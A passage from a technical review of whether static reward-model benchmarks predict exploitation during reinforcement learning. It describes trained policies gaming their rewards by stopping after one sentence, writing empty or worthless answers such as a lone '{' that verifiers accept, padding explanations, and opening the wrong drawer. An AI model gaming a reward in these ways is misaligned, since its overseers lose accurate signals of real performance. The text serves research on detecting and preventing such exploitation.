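Some of the rise to 0.82 comes from taking the wrong answers from a mix of models. When they all came from a single model, $r^2$ was 0.50 with Gemma2-27B, 0.68 with Qwen1.5-7B, 0.70 with DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.75 with Mixtral-8x7B. A second random draw from the mix also gave 0.82. The result can therefore vary a good deal with the single model chosen, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which one to choose.

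Kim and colleagues also recreated RM-Bench's design for these problems, using one right and one wrong answer from GPT-4o, each written in three styles. They compared this with a design that used three right and three wrong answers from a range of models. Both designs give nine pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the score is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. The table below shows these results and two others for comparison. The last column uses the MetaMATH policy's accuracy after PPO and is calculated from the scores the paper lists for ten reward models.

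| Test | $r^2$ with oracle $\gamma$ | $r^2$ with accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written right answer, wrong one from untuned GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| One right and one wrong GPT-4o answer, three styles each | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o rewrite, one wrong answer from a mix of models | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Three right and three wrong answers from a mix of models | 0.89 | 0.83 |

RM-Bench's design predicted exploitation much better than RewardBench's, in line with Liu and colleagues' own result, but much worse than a single loose comparison for each problem. To check whether differences in length between the styles caused this, the researchers kept only the three comparisons in which both answers had the same style. These are the closest to matched pairs, and $r^2$ fell further, to 0.34. The order was the same with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, where the values down the table were 0.01,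 0.32, 0.60 and 0.71.

Close matching alone therefore didn't make a good test. One likely reason is that the three restyled wrong answers all contained the same mistake. When Kim and colleagues measured how much the wrong answers to a problem differed in meaning, the restyled ones were only about a fifth as spread out as those from different models. Another is that GPT-4o's wrong answers may not resemble the errors of two much smaller policies, whereas the mix included answers from several weaker models. It may also matter that the test didn't copy RM-Bench perfectly, since the rebuilt wrong answers were artificial and their concise versions were nearly as long as the detailed ones. Finally, the study covers only mathematics, where a bias towards Markdown or friendly detail may do less harm than in chat.

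None of the 16 designs used single-edit pairs. Minimal pairs would take the change that helped most one step further, because a correct solution and a copy with one altered number differ only in the error. But if one model wrote all the solutions and an editor chose all the errors, the pairs would lack the variety that also helped. Editing solutions from many models, with errors copied from real attempts, might combine the two advantages. The study did not test whether such pairs would do better than 0.82.

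### The best predictor depends on the use

Under a stricter scoring rule, a problem counts as passed only if all three right answers score above all three wrong ones. This raised $r^2$ with $\gamma$ from 0.89 to 0.94, the highest of the 16 designs, but lowered $r^2$ with accuracy after PPO from 0.83 to 0.74. Kim and colleagues interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law, and advise developers to use $\gamma$ to check a benchmark instead of designing the benchmark to match it. They attribute the difference to the fact that best-of-n depends on which answer scores highest, while PPO needs a steady signal across all answers.

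The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a decline is weak. The PPO comparison has only ten reward models, and the difference between 0.83 and 0.74 could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.3 by the test described below). The PPO policies also differed little. Their accuracies ranged from 26.0% to 30.2%, each with a standard error of about two percentage points on 500 problems.

Kim and colleagues also tested their design on code and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. On code, it predicted the results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. On safety, RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation with the outcome, so a developer who chose by its safety score would have tended to pick a worse reward model. The new design had a positive rank correlation above 0.6, though its $r^2$ wasn't significant. The safety outcome was whether the policy refused or complied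 appropriately on 200 prompts, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers attribute some of the instability to the judge. With only nine reward models, the study can't establish why the correlation was negative, but the result suggests that a finding from one domain may not hold in another.

### When the policy and the reward model have different origins

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on a larger scale. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven benchmarks. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model not yet trained on preferences. They deliberately used a weak model because stronger ones gave too many right answers for the choice to matter. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the average quality of its choices was 0.87. Factuality, one of the test's six parts, predicted that average best. This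 is mildly encouraging for minimal pairs because Factuality includes answers with subtle planted errors, but the answers also differ in other ways throughout, and the study measured quality after only light selection.

The PPO experiments used 17 reward models, with the same Tulu model as the initial policy. The paper lists each reward model's scores on five static tests alongside its best-of-16 and PPO results. The table shows the ranges for RM-Bench, with accuracy in per cent and the best-of-16 and PPO results as benchmark averages.

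| Reward models | RM-Bench | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, trained on prompts like those used in PPO | 65.9–69.1 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three similar ones, made poor on purpose with flipped preferences | 33.1–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 70.1–71.2 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on a Tulu model, trained on other prompts | 66.1–67.3 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

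The initial policy scored 54.1. Training with each of the nine reward models in the top row raised the score to about 60, and the reward model with the lowest RM-Bench score (65.9) produced the best policy (60.7). Among these nine, the correlation between RM-Bench and PPO results is −0.32. The other four static tests predict PPO results no better, with correlations between −0.44 and 0.12.

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RM-Bench scores and performed best in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with them hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, because PPO worked well in their experiments only when the reward model's underlying language model came from the same line of development as the policy. Two models can belong to different lines even if they share a base model and differ only in later training, as Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama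 3.1 8B Instruct do. A mismatch in training prompts had a similar but smaller effect. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't remove the gap.

Without the three deliberately poor models, RM-Bench scores correlate at 0.81 with best-of-16 results and −0.72 with PPO results, for the same 14 reward models. The Llama-based models judged the initial Tulu policy's answers more accurately than the others did, so their judgments probably got worse once PPO had changed those answers. The paper doesn't report whether proxy reward kept rising, so this would fit either exploitation or slow learning. A test with fixed answers can't detect a dependence on lineage unless it also accounts for the policy.

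The PPO figures are also limited as evidence about exploitation because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run over several settings. If a policy improved and then declined as it exploited the reward model, the reported score would be its peak. A developer with good tests can also stop training at the peak, but a static test that predicts the peak score doesn't predict the later decline.

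### Comparing two predictors

Most of these correlations come from small groups of reward models. With 14 models, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval from about 0.27 to 0.90, which includes both weak and very strong relations. The usual formula for this interval also assumes that the models are independent, but the 14 models Kim and colleagues used include several pairs that share a developer.

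The range of the reward models matters as much as their number. Among all 12 Tulu-based models trained on matching prompts, RM-Bench has a correlation of 0.97 with PPO results, because three of them are terrible and both measures show it. Among the nine good ones it is −0.32. Their RM-Bench scores have a standard deviation of about 1 point, compared with about 11 for all 12. If $u$ is the ratio of these two standard deviations and the relation is a straight line with even scatter, a correlation $r$ in the full group shrinks in the narrow one to

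$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

With $r=0.97$ and $u=0.09$, this gives about 0.3. So even a test that correlates almost perfectly with exploitability in the wider group would be expected to correlate only weakly among the nine, and with so few models, −0.32 isn't clearly different from 0.3. Developers usually choose among good reward models, so the correlation in the narrow group is the relevant one, but it is also the hardest to estimate.

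To show that matched pairs predict better than something else, it isn't enough to report the two correlations side by side. Both tests score the same reward models, so their correlations with the outcome tend to rise and fall together by chance. Williams's test allows for this. If two tests have correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the outcome and $r_{12}$ with each other, over $n$ reward models, it computes

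$$t=(r_1-r_2)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}{2\,\frac{n-1}{n-3}\,D+\bar r^{\,2}(1-r_{12})^3}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$, $D=1-r_1^2-r_2^2-r_{12}^2+2r_1r_2r_{12}$, and $t$ has $n-3$ degrees of freedom. Applied to the scores that Kim and colleagues published, it gives p ≈ 0.04 for the advantage of RM-Bench's design over RewardBench's, and p ≈ 0.004 for the advantage of three varied answers a side over RM-Bench's design. Those differences are probably real for these problems and this policy, though the same 500 problems supplied both the tests and $\gamma$, which may flatter all the designs.

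Regression can show how much a second test adds to the first by predicting the outcome from the first test alone and then from both. In the same data, RewardBench's design alone accounts for 3% of the variation in oracle $\gamma$, and adding RM-Bench's design raises this to 47%. But the single pairs with varied wrong answers account for 82% alone, and adding RM-Bench's design raises this only to 83%. The more closely matched answers therefore added almost no predictive information beyond what the looser pairs provided.

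Neither calculation compares a matched test with aggregate preference accuracy, since all 16 designs pair right answers with wrong ones. The tests in common use may also be hard to tell apart, because scores on RM-Bench and RewardBench have a correlation of 0.98 across Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models. If accuracy on minimal pairs had a true correlation of 0.75 with exploitation, accuracy on ordinary pairs had one of 0.60, and the two tests had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, a study would need about 60 reward models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 experiment had enough, with 113, but a PPO study of 60 reward models would need more than three times as many training runs as theirs.

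## Can a reward model pass static tests and still be exploited?

Measuring a correlation takes many reward models, but a few detailed cases can show how one with good static scores fails in training. Several of these cases involve process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested such models on edited solutions and then trained policies against them.

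### Eight edits to a worked solution

Their test set, PRM-BiasBench, starts from ProcessBench, a public collection of language models' mathematics solutions in which annotators marked the first wrong step. GPT-4o edited these solutions or their questions in eight ways. Four edits keep the reasoning intact: rephrasing a step, making it wordier, making it terser, and reordering its contents. The other four should lower the score. The first replaces the question with an unrelated one, the second removes it, and the third changes its numbers but not the solution's. In one example, Jeff's workplace is now 8 miles away, but the solution still has him walking 3. The fourth adds an unfounded assumption to a step, such as that two numbers are both greater than 20. Of these four edits, only the last produces a strict minimal pair, because the others change the prompt and leave the answer alone.

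GPT-4o then checked that the harmless edits preserved the mathematics and that the harmful ones contained the intended fault. The researchers also inspected every pair whose score moved by more than 0.5 and discarded those with other problems. This inspection can miss a "harmful" edit that does no harm, such as adding an assumption that no later step uses, because the score would barely move. ProcessBench also includes wrong solutions, whose scores may already have been too low to fall much. Some of the small penalties below may therefore be due to the pairs themselves.

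The table gives the average change in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changed numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
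| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models correctly ignore changes in wording. Qwen's model penalises changed numbers and invented assumptions much more heavily than Skywork's does, so a developer choosing by these results would probably pick Qwen's. The figures for unrelated questions are less reliable. According to the paper's main text, Skywork's model reliably penalises this edit, with most scores falling by about 0.8. But the reported average fall is 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so scores could have fallen that far in at most about 15% of pairs.

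A separate stage used gradients to search for text that inflates the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. This worked well against a small Skywork model but failed against Qwen's.

### Training against the same kind of models

Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The reward came only from the process reward model. With Qwen's process reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop.

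The way the step scores become one reward explains why this works. Qwen's model learned to locate the first error in a solution, so the researchers used its lowest step score as the reward for the whole solution:

$$R(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\min_{i\le n} r_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R(s_1,\dots,s_n,s_{n+1})\le R(s_1,\dots,s_n).$$

Adding a step can lower this reward but never raise it. The opening sentence contains no mistake, so a score near 1 is reasonable for it as a step, but that score makes no sense as a reward for solving the problem. This policy could solve very few of the problems, so it earned more reward by stopping before the mathematics than by making real attempts, nearly all of which would have included a wrong step and risked a low score.

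Skywork's model estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and the policy's reward was the model's score for the final step. In this run the reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The policy wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong.

To find out how much of this gain came from style, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's answers to problems from the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the initial policy and 0.641 for the trained one, and rephrasing reduced the latter to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

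$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%.$$

The other 57% may come partly from features that rephrasing keeps, such as the number and order of steps. It isn't necessarily due to better reasoning, since accuracy stayed near zero. The comparison lacks rephrased answers from the initial policy, which would show how much rephrasing lowers the reward when a policy hasn't been optimised.

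Two reward models are too few to show how static scores relate to exploitation in general. The Skywork comparison is the weaker of the two because the static test used the 7-billion-parameter model and the training run used the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The Qwen result doesn't have that mismatch, but it comes from a weak policy on very hard problems, where the incentive to avoid attempting them was unusually strong.

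### Empty answers from stronger policies

Policies that can solve many of their training problems also collapse in this way. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on solutions with human labels for each step. It averaged 57.5 on ProcessBench, above the previous best of 56.5. The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for finding the first error in wrong solutions and one for recognising that correct solutions have none. When the model picked from 1,024 sampled answers to each problem in the MATH data set, 62.6% of its choices were correct, compared with 57.4% for taking the most common answer.

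Every policy trained on this reward model alone eventually exploited it. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training first raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 39.5% to 49.3%. Then, at about step 270, the proxy reward jumped and the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Policies that failed this way wrote irrelevant pleasantries or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for each step can't depend on whether anything follows.

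How soon a policy exploited the reward model depended on how training combined the step scores. The runs above credited each step with the lowest score from that point on. When the researchers instead used the usual sum of later scores, training collapsed at step 25. The reward model scored preliminary thinking highly and wrong solution steps poorly, so the policy learned to produce preliminary thinking without solving the problem. The reward model and its ProcessBench score were the same in both cases. Adding a reward based on the correct final answers for a tenth of the training problems kept training stable and raised the best average accuracy to 53.3%.

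In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) reused this training setup to compare two reward models built on the same language model and the same solutions. One learned from human labels for each step, and the other learned without labels, from the probabilities that the underlying language model gave to marking each step correct or incorrect. Their average accuracies at picking the best of eight answers were almost identical, at 60.0% and 60.1%. But when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the policy, training with the model that learned from human labels collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations, while training with the other finished without any sign of exploitation.

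The unlabelled model averages about 48 on ProcessBench, well below the 57.5 of the model that Cheng and colleagues trained, but the two studies used different underlying language models, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Another policy, Qwen2.5-7B, exploited both of the reward models that Gadetsky and colleagues compared, including the unlabelled one. Gadetsky and colleagues haven't fully explained why the unlabelled model resisted exploitation better.

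### A verifier that got better and failed

When the correct final answer to a mathematics problem is known, a verifier only has to check whether the policy's answer matches it. Programs with hand-written rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones written in an unexpected form, such as 45° instead of π/4. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, therefore had a language model reconsider the answers the rules had rejected.

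The base verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. The researchers fine-tuned a copy on about 20,000 of the base model's judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised average precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall (the share of right answers accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62.

The researchers then used each verifier, together with the rules, to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the DeepscaleR data set. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o judged answers to 1,000 training questions to provide the gold reward. With the base verifier, proxy and gold reward stayed close together, and the policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks peaked at 57.3%. With the fine-tuned verifier, the proxy reward surged after about 450 steps, while gold reward fell steeply and the policy's accuracy collapsed. The policy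 had learned to produce certain answers that the verifier accepted even though they had no mathematical content. Even its best checkpoint reached only 55.6%, little better than the 55.0% from the rules alone.

The policy also exploited the fine-tuned verifier on a second mathematics data set and on a set of general science questions, where it ended up slightly worse than before training (35.9% against 36.4%). Those runs didn't include the base verifier, so the direct comparison comes only from DeepscaleR. In the static tests, the fine-tuned verifier's prompt also included the original question, while the base verifier's contained only the two answers to compare.

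Fine-tuning made the verifier accept more right answers and more wrong ones on DeepscaleR, which hints at a problem that overall accuracy hides. Recall rose from 0.50 to 0.58, but precision slipped from 0.70 to 0.69. For every 100 right answers in the test, the base verifier would have accepted about 21 wrong ones and the fine-tuned verifier about 26.

Huang and colleagues also trained with two more accurate verifiers from other groups. To test all four for weaknesses, they wrote 13 types of worthless answer, some with no content and some containing text meant to make the verifier accept them.

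| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Worthless answers accepted | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 12.3% | No |
| Fine-tuned, 1.5B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 18.8% | Yes |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 7.7% | No |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.4% | No |

Higher accuracy therefore didn't make verifiers more exploitable in general, since the two most accurate ones resisted exploitation. With xVerify, the gap between proxy and gold reward never exceeded 0.004 at the reported checkpoints. Huang and colleagues attribute this to xVerify giving a verdict directly, without writing out reasoning that a misleading answer could steer. But general-verifier does write out its reasoning, and the policies didn't exploit it in these runs either.

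Ranking the verifiers by how often they accept worthless answers puts the exploited one last, but ranking them by precision or recall does not. The acceptance rates aren't a true forecast, however, because the researchers based the probes partly on answers the policy had already used to exploit the fine-tuned verifier.

### One good score over two kinds of failure

A reward model can also score well overall while failing on cases that training will make more common. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Robometer, a reward model that takes eight frames of video and estimates whether a robot has followed an instruction. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The gold measure was the simulator's record of which drawers had moved.

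Before training, the policy made 512 attempts. It succeeded in 17.2%, opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% and otherwise failed in the rest. Robometer's accuracy over all pairs of a success and a failure, which robotics papers call the AUROC, was 0.850. But accuracy was 0.914 when the failure was of the ordinary kind and only 0.539, close to chance, when the robot had opened the wrong drawer. Wrong-drawer attempts made up just 17% of the failures, so they hardly affected the total:

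$$0.17\times 0.539+0.83\times 0.914\approx 0.850.$$

Five training runs with Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points on average and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. A developer who watched only the success rate would have thought training with Robometer was working. The difference persisted on a physical robot, where policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's measure.

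Poor accuracy on the wrong-drawer pairs looks like the obvious cause, but Luo and colleagues show that it isn't quite the right quantity. Under a KL penalty with a large weight $\beta$, which keeps optimisation weak, the probability $p(c)$ of an outcome $c$ changes according to

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)}=\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r].$$

An outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over everything the policy does. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both had to become more common, at the expense of ordinary failures. Robometer correctly scored successes above wrong-drawer failures on average, but wrong-drawer failures would still have increased unless they scored below about 0.27, the average of all the other attempts.

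In smaller experiments on the drawer task, the increase in wrong-drawer failures correlated at 0.80 with how far their reward exceeded the average, but at only 0.10 with the reward model's accuracy on pairs of a success and a wrong-drawer failure. These correlations come from only five training runs with the same reward model, so the formula and the full-size runs are better evidence.

On a different task, comparing successes directly with wrong-object failures did give the right prediction. The robot had to stack a red cube with a similar decoy nearby, and the initial policy chose between them mostly by position, so a wrong stack replaced a right one rather than an ordinary failure. In one arrangement, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average of 0.67 and right stacks 0.55, and training raised wrong stacks from 20% of attempts to 69%. In two other arrangements, where the researchers had predicted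 no increase, wrong stacks disappeared. Across both tasks, their rule predicted the direction of change correctly in all nine studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. Applying the rule requires knowing what the policy would otherwise have done, which a set of pairs doesn't record.

### Which failures would better pairs have caught?

One more type of pair would have been enough to catch the empty answers. It would compare a correct solution with its own opening sentence, scoring both the same way as in the training run. If the reward is the lowest step score, the full solution can at best tie. ProcessBench doesn't reveal this because it tests whether a model can find the first wrong step and never compares rewards for whole answers. PRM-BiasBench doesn't either, because none of its edits cuts a solution short.

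A one-word edit would also have exposed Robometer's error with drawers. Luo and colleagues rescored existing videos after changing "middle" to "top" in the instruction. Robometer still gave higher scores to videos in which the robot opened the middle drawer, by 0.75 to 0.60. Its scores evidently depended on whether the task was to open a drawer, but not on which drawer the instruction named. But a reward model could pass this test and still give wrong-drawer failures more than the average reward. To predict whether those failures would become more common, we would need the sizes of the scores and a sample of the policy's other attempts.

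Pairs of correct and worthless answers would have revealed the fine-tuned verifier's weakness, but they would also have counted against its base model, which accepted 12.3% of such worthless answers and yet was not exploited during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the base model. If so, the base model was also vulnerable, but the policy rarely produced answers that could exploit it.

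The run that collapsed at step 25 and the one that lasted until step 270 shared a reward model but used its scores differently. No set of pairs that tests only how well the reward model judges individual steps would therefore have distinguished the two runs.

A static test would probably also have missed the style that inflated Skywork's scores. Rephrasing lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by 0.02 on average, and those of the trained policy's answers by 0.17. Part of that difference may come from the change in model size, but it is also consistent with the policy having developed the style during training. In that case, pairs made from ordinary solutions would contain too little of the style to measure.

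## Can probing before training predict which errors a policy will exploit?

A developer can probe a verifier or judge with answers of known quality before training a policy against it. Whether the results predict exploitation depends on what the probe measures. Two studies from November 2026 tried different measures and then trained policies to check them. One measured a verifier's pairwise error rate, which is how often it prefers the worse of two controlled answers. The other multiplied how often a judge accepts a particular kind of worthless answer by how often the policy writes that kind of answer.

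### An exact reward for explanations

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a computer can calculate the true reward of every answer. The task concerns gates, which are short programs that allow or block an AI agent's tool calls, such as sending an email. A gate applies an ordered list of rules to ten features of the request, including the user's role, the level of authentication and whether the message contains personal data. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can try them all.

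The policy reads a request, the gate's rules and its decision, and writes a few sentences explaining the decision. A program then picks out the features that the explanation cites. A set of features is sufficient if their values alone guarantee the decision, whatever the values of the others. It is minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee. Write $E$ for the cited features and $U$ for all features that belong to at least one minimal set. Precision and recall are

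$$P=\frac{|E\cap U|}{|E|},\qquad R=\max_{m}\frac{|E\cap m|}{|m|},$$

where $m$ ranges over the minimal sets. The exact reward is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. For example, one explanation cited eight features, of which only three mattered. Its recall was 1 and its precision 3/8, so its reward was 0.55.

### Auditing degraded verifiers

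The researchers degraded this reward in seven ways that resemble the shortcuts in real verifiers. They then tested each degraded verifier on template-generated explanations for 60 requests. Some explanations cited exactly one minimal set, some cited half of one, every feature, no features or only irrelevant ones, and others stated the wrong decision. These explanations aren't strict minimal pairs, but they differ mainly in which features they cite, and the researchers knew the true reward of each.

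Selection error is the probability that a verifier prefers the text with the lower true reward, with ties counted as one half. It equals one minus pairwise accuracy if accuracy also counts ties as one half. The signed gap is the average of the verifier's score minus the exact reward. It is positive for an optimistic verifier, which overrates answers on average, and negative for a pessimistic one.

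Arunkumar and colleagues trained a policy, Qwen3-4B, against each verifier for 150 steps, using GRPO's group-relative advantages. They also scored every answer with the exact reward, but did not use those scores in training. The last column of the table gives the true reward on 96 requests from gates the policy had not seen. The initial policy scored 0.731 on these requests. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two runs.

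| Verifier | Difference from the exact reward | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps with a learning signal | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0 | 93%, 84% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 55%, 66% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Ignores precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 50% | 0.692 |
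| Outcome-only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 9% | 0.714 |
| Coarse | Treats some related features as one | 0.036 | +0.020 | 94%, 92% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.080 | −0.027 | 100% | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | The same with 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 100% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | The same with 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 100% | 0.641 |
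| Stale | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 89%, 97% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Judge | A language model finds the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 83% | 0.865 |

The policy exploited the sufficiency verifier by padding, or citing more features than it needed. Citing every feature guarantees the decision, so the verifier can't penalise it. In one run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other, the verifier's score on the unseen gates ended at 0.940 while the true reward was 0.667. The explanations became shorter in both runs, so a check on length would have missed the problem. The recall-only verifier can't penalise padding either, and training against it also produced padding.

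The outcome-only verifier had a selection error of 0.504 on an earlier set of probes from a single gate, no better than chance, yet the policy didn't exploit it. Nearly every explanation stated the correct decision and earned full marks. In 137 of 150 steps, all the answers in a group had the same score, so their advantages were zero. Selection error can't distinguish a verifier that gives everything the same score from one that prefers the right text half the time and the wrong text the other half.

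Noise lowered the true reward about as much as the sufficiency verifier did, but the noisy verifiers underrated the policy's answers, and their scores fell further than the true reward. A high selection error therefore predicted a lower true reward in both cases, and the sign of the gap between the verifier's score and the true reward distinguished exploitation from a loss of useful signal.

The judge was a language model, Claude Haiku. At the start of training, it scored the policy's answers 0.884 on average, when their true reward averaged 0.731, so the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. But it ranked the probes well, and the policy ended up doing about as well as policies trained on the exact reward. A verifier that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm under GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which removes the excess.

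### Damage per unit of error

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the final true reward of policies trained on the exact reward, 0.871 on average, minus that of the policy in question. They summarise their results as

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps with a learning signal, which a short pilot run can estimate. The fitted value of $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. Per unit of error that reaches the policy, optimistic verifiers therefore did about 2.3 times as much damage.

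For the first sufficiency run the formula gives $1.81\times0.209\times0.547\approx0.207$, and the measured damage was 0.204. With 15% noise it gives 0.148, below the measured 0.193 and 0.223. It is least accurate for the outcome-only verifier, where it predicts 0.071 and the measured damage was 0.158.

Selection error correlated with damage even without the other two terms. The published figures give a correlation of 0.72 across the 13 runs with degraded verifiers, or 0.88 without the outcome-only run. This is good evidence that pairwise accuracy on controlled answers can predict damage. But the 13 runs cover only nine verifiers, three of which differ only in the amount of noise, and the researchers fitted the formula after seeing the results. They also didn't measure accuracy on ordinary preference pairs, so we can't tell whether accuracy on the controlled answers predicted damage any better.

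There is some theoretical support for the claim that optimistic errors do more harm. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves that, for best-of-n with a pass-or-fail verifier, false acceptances limit the accuracy that can be reached, while false rejections alone only slow the approach to perfect accuracy. But Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment with random errors on school mathematics in which false rejections did more harm.

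When the researchers repeated the work with different software, two base models and several training settings, the sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten comparisons, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. The ordering also held. $\beta$ was 0.565 for optimistic verifiers and 0.175 for pessimistic ones, a ratio of 3.2, but the ratio's 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

The size of the damage did not replicate. In the original runs with the sufficiency verifier, the policy lost 0.218 on average, while in the repeats it lost between 0.017 and 0.096. For the first repeat, the original formula predicted a loss of 0.311, but the policy lost 0.084. The researchers tested whether three technical differences explained the gap (the number of trainable parameters, the precision of the base model and the precision of the trained weights), and none did. A stronger starting policy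 did turn a negligible loss into a clear one for Phi-3.5-mini, the smaller of the two base models. The verifier's audit was the same in both cases, so the damage depended partly on something the audit doesn't measure.

### Which flaw does the policy find first?

We can't tell from a selection error of 0.2 which mistakes the policy will exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore examined flaws one at a time. They audited seven judges that compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. They probed these judges with 14 patterns of worthless answer, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, a bare claim that the answer is correct, and random characters.

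They measured each judge's false-positive rate on each pattern over 471 problems, and the rates differed greatly between judges. xVerify-0.5B-I accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the largest of the seven, accepted "{" on 84.7% but no other pattern on more than 3.2%.

Next they measured propensity, the share of the starting policy's answers that follow a pattern. Each training step used 256 answers, so the expected number of rewarded answers per step is

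$$\text{exposure}=256\times\text{propensity}\times\text{false-positive rate}.$$

Suppose a policy answers "{" 3% of the time and the judge accepts it 63% of the time, the same rate as the fine-tuned verifier whose collapse Huang and colleagues reported. The exposure is $256\times0.03\times0.63\approx4.8$. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy writes only 0.5% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. Exposure therefore predicts that the policy will exploit "{" first, even though its false-positive rate is lower.

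The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such answers. Only 19 of 174,760 samples followed any of the 14 patterns, which gives an exposure below 0.03 even if a judge accepted them all. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with worthless ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and together the patterns made up about a quarter. The researchers trained three versions of the policy and rotated the doses so that every pattern appeared at every dose.

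The researchers then ran GRPO 36 times, with the judge as the only source of reward. Twenty-four runs combined four judges with three versions of the policy and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Nine more used three other judges on hard problems, and three used a policy without planted patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of accepted wrong answers of that type had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

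Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs it had neither, so it could be identified only from the product of the two measures.

The researchers also tested how well each measure separated exploited from unexploited patterns in the 24 runs with the original four judges. AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one exploited and one unexploited pattern, that a measure ranks correctly.

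| Measure | AUROC | Correctly identified the first exploited pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 | 12 of 12 |
| False-positive rate | 0.937 | 6 of 12 |
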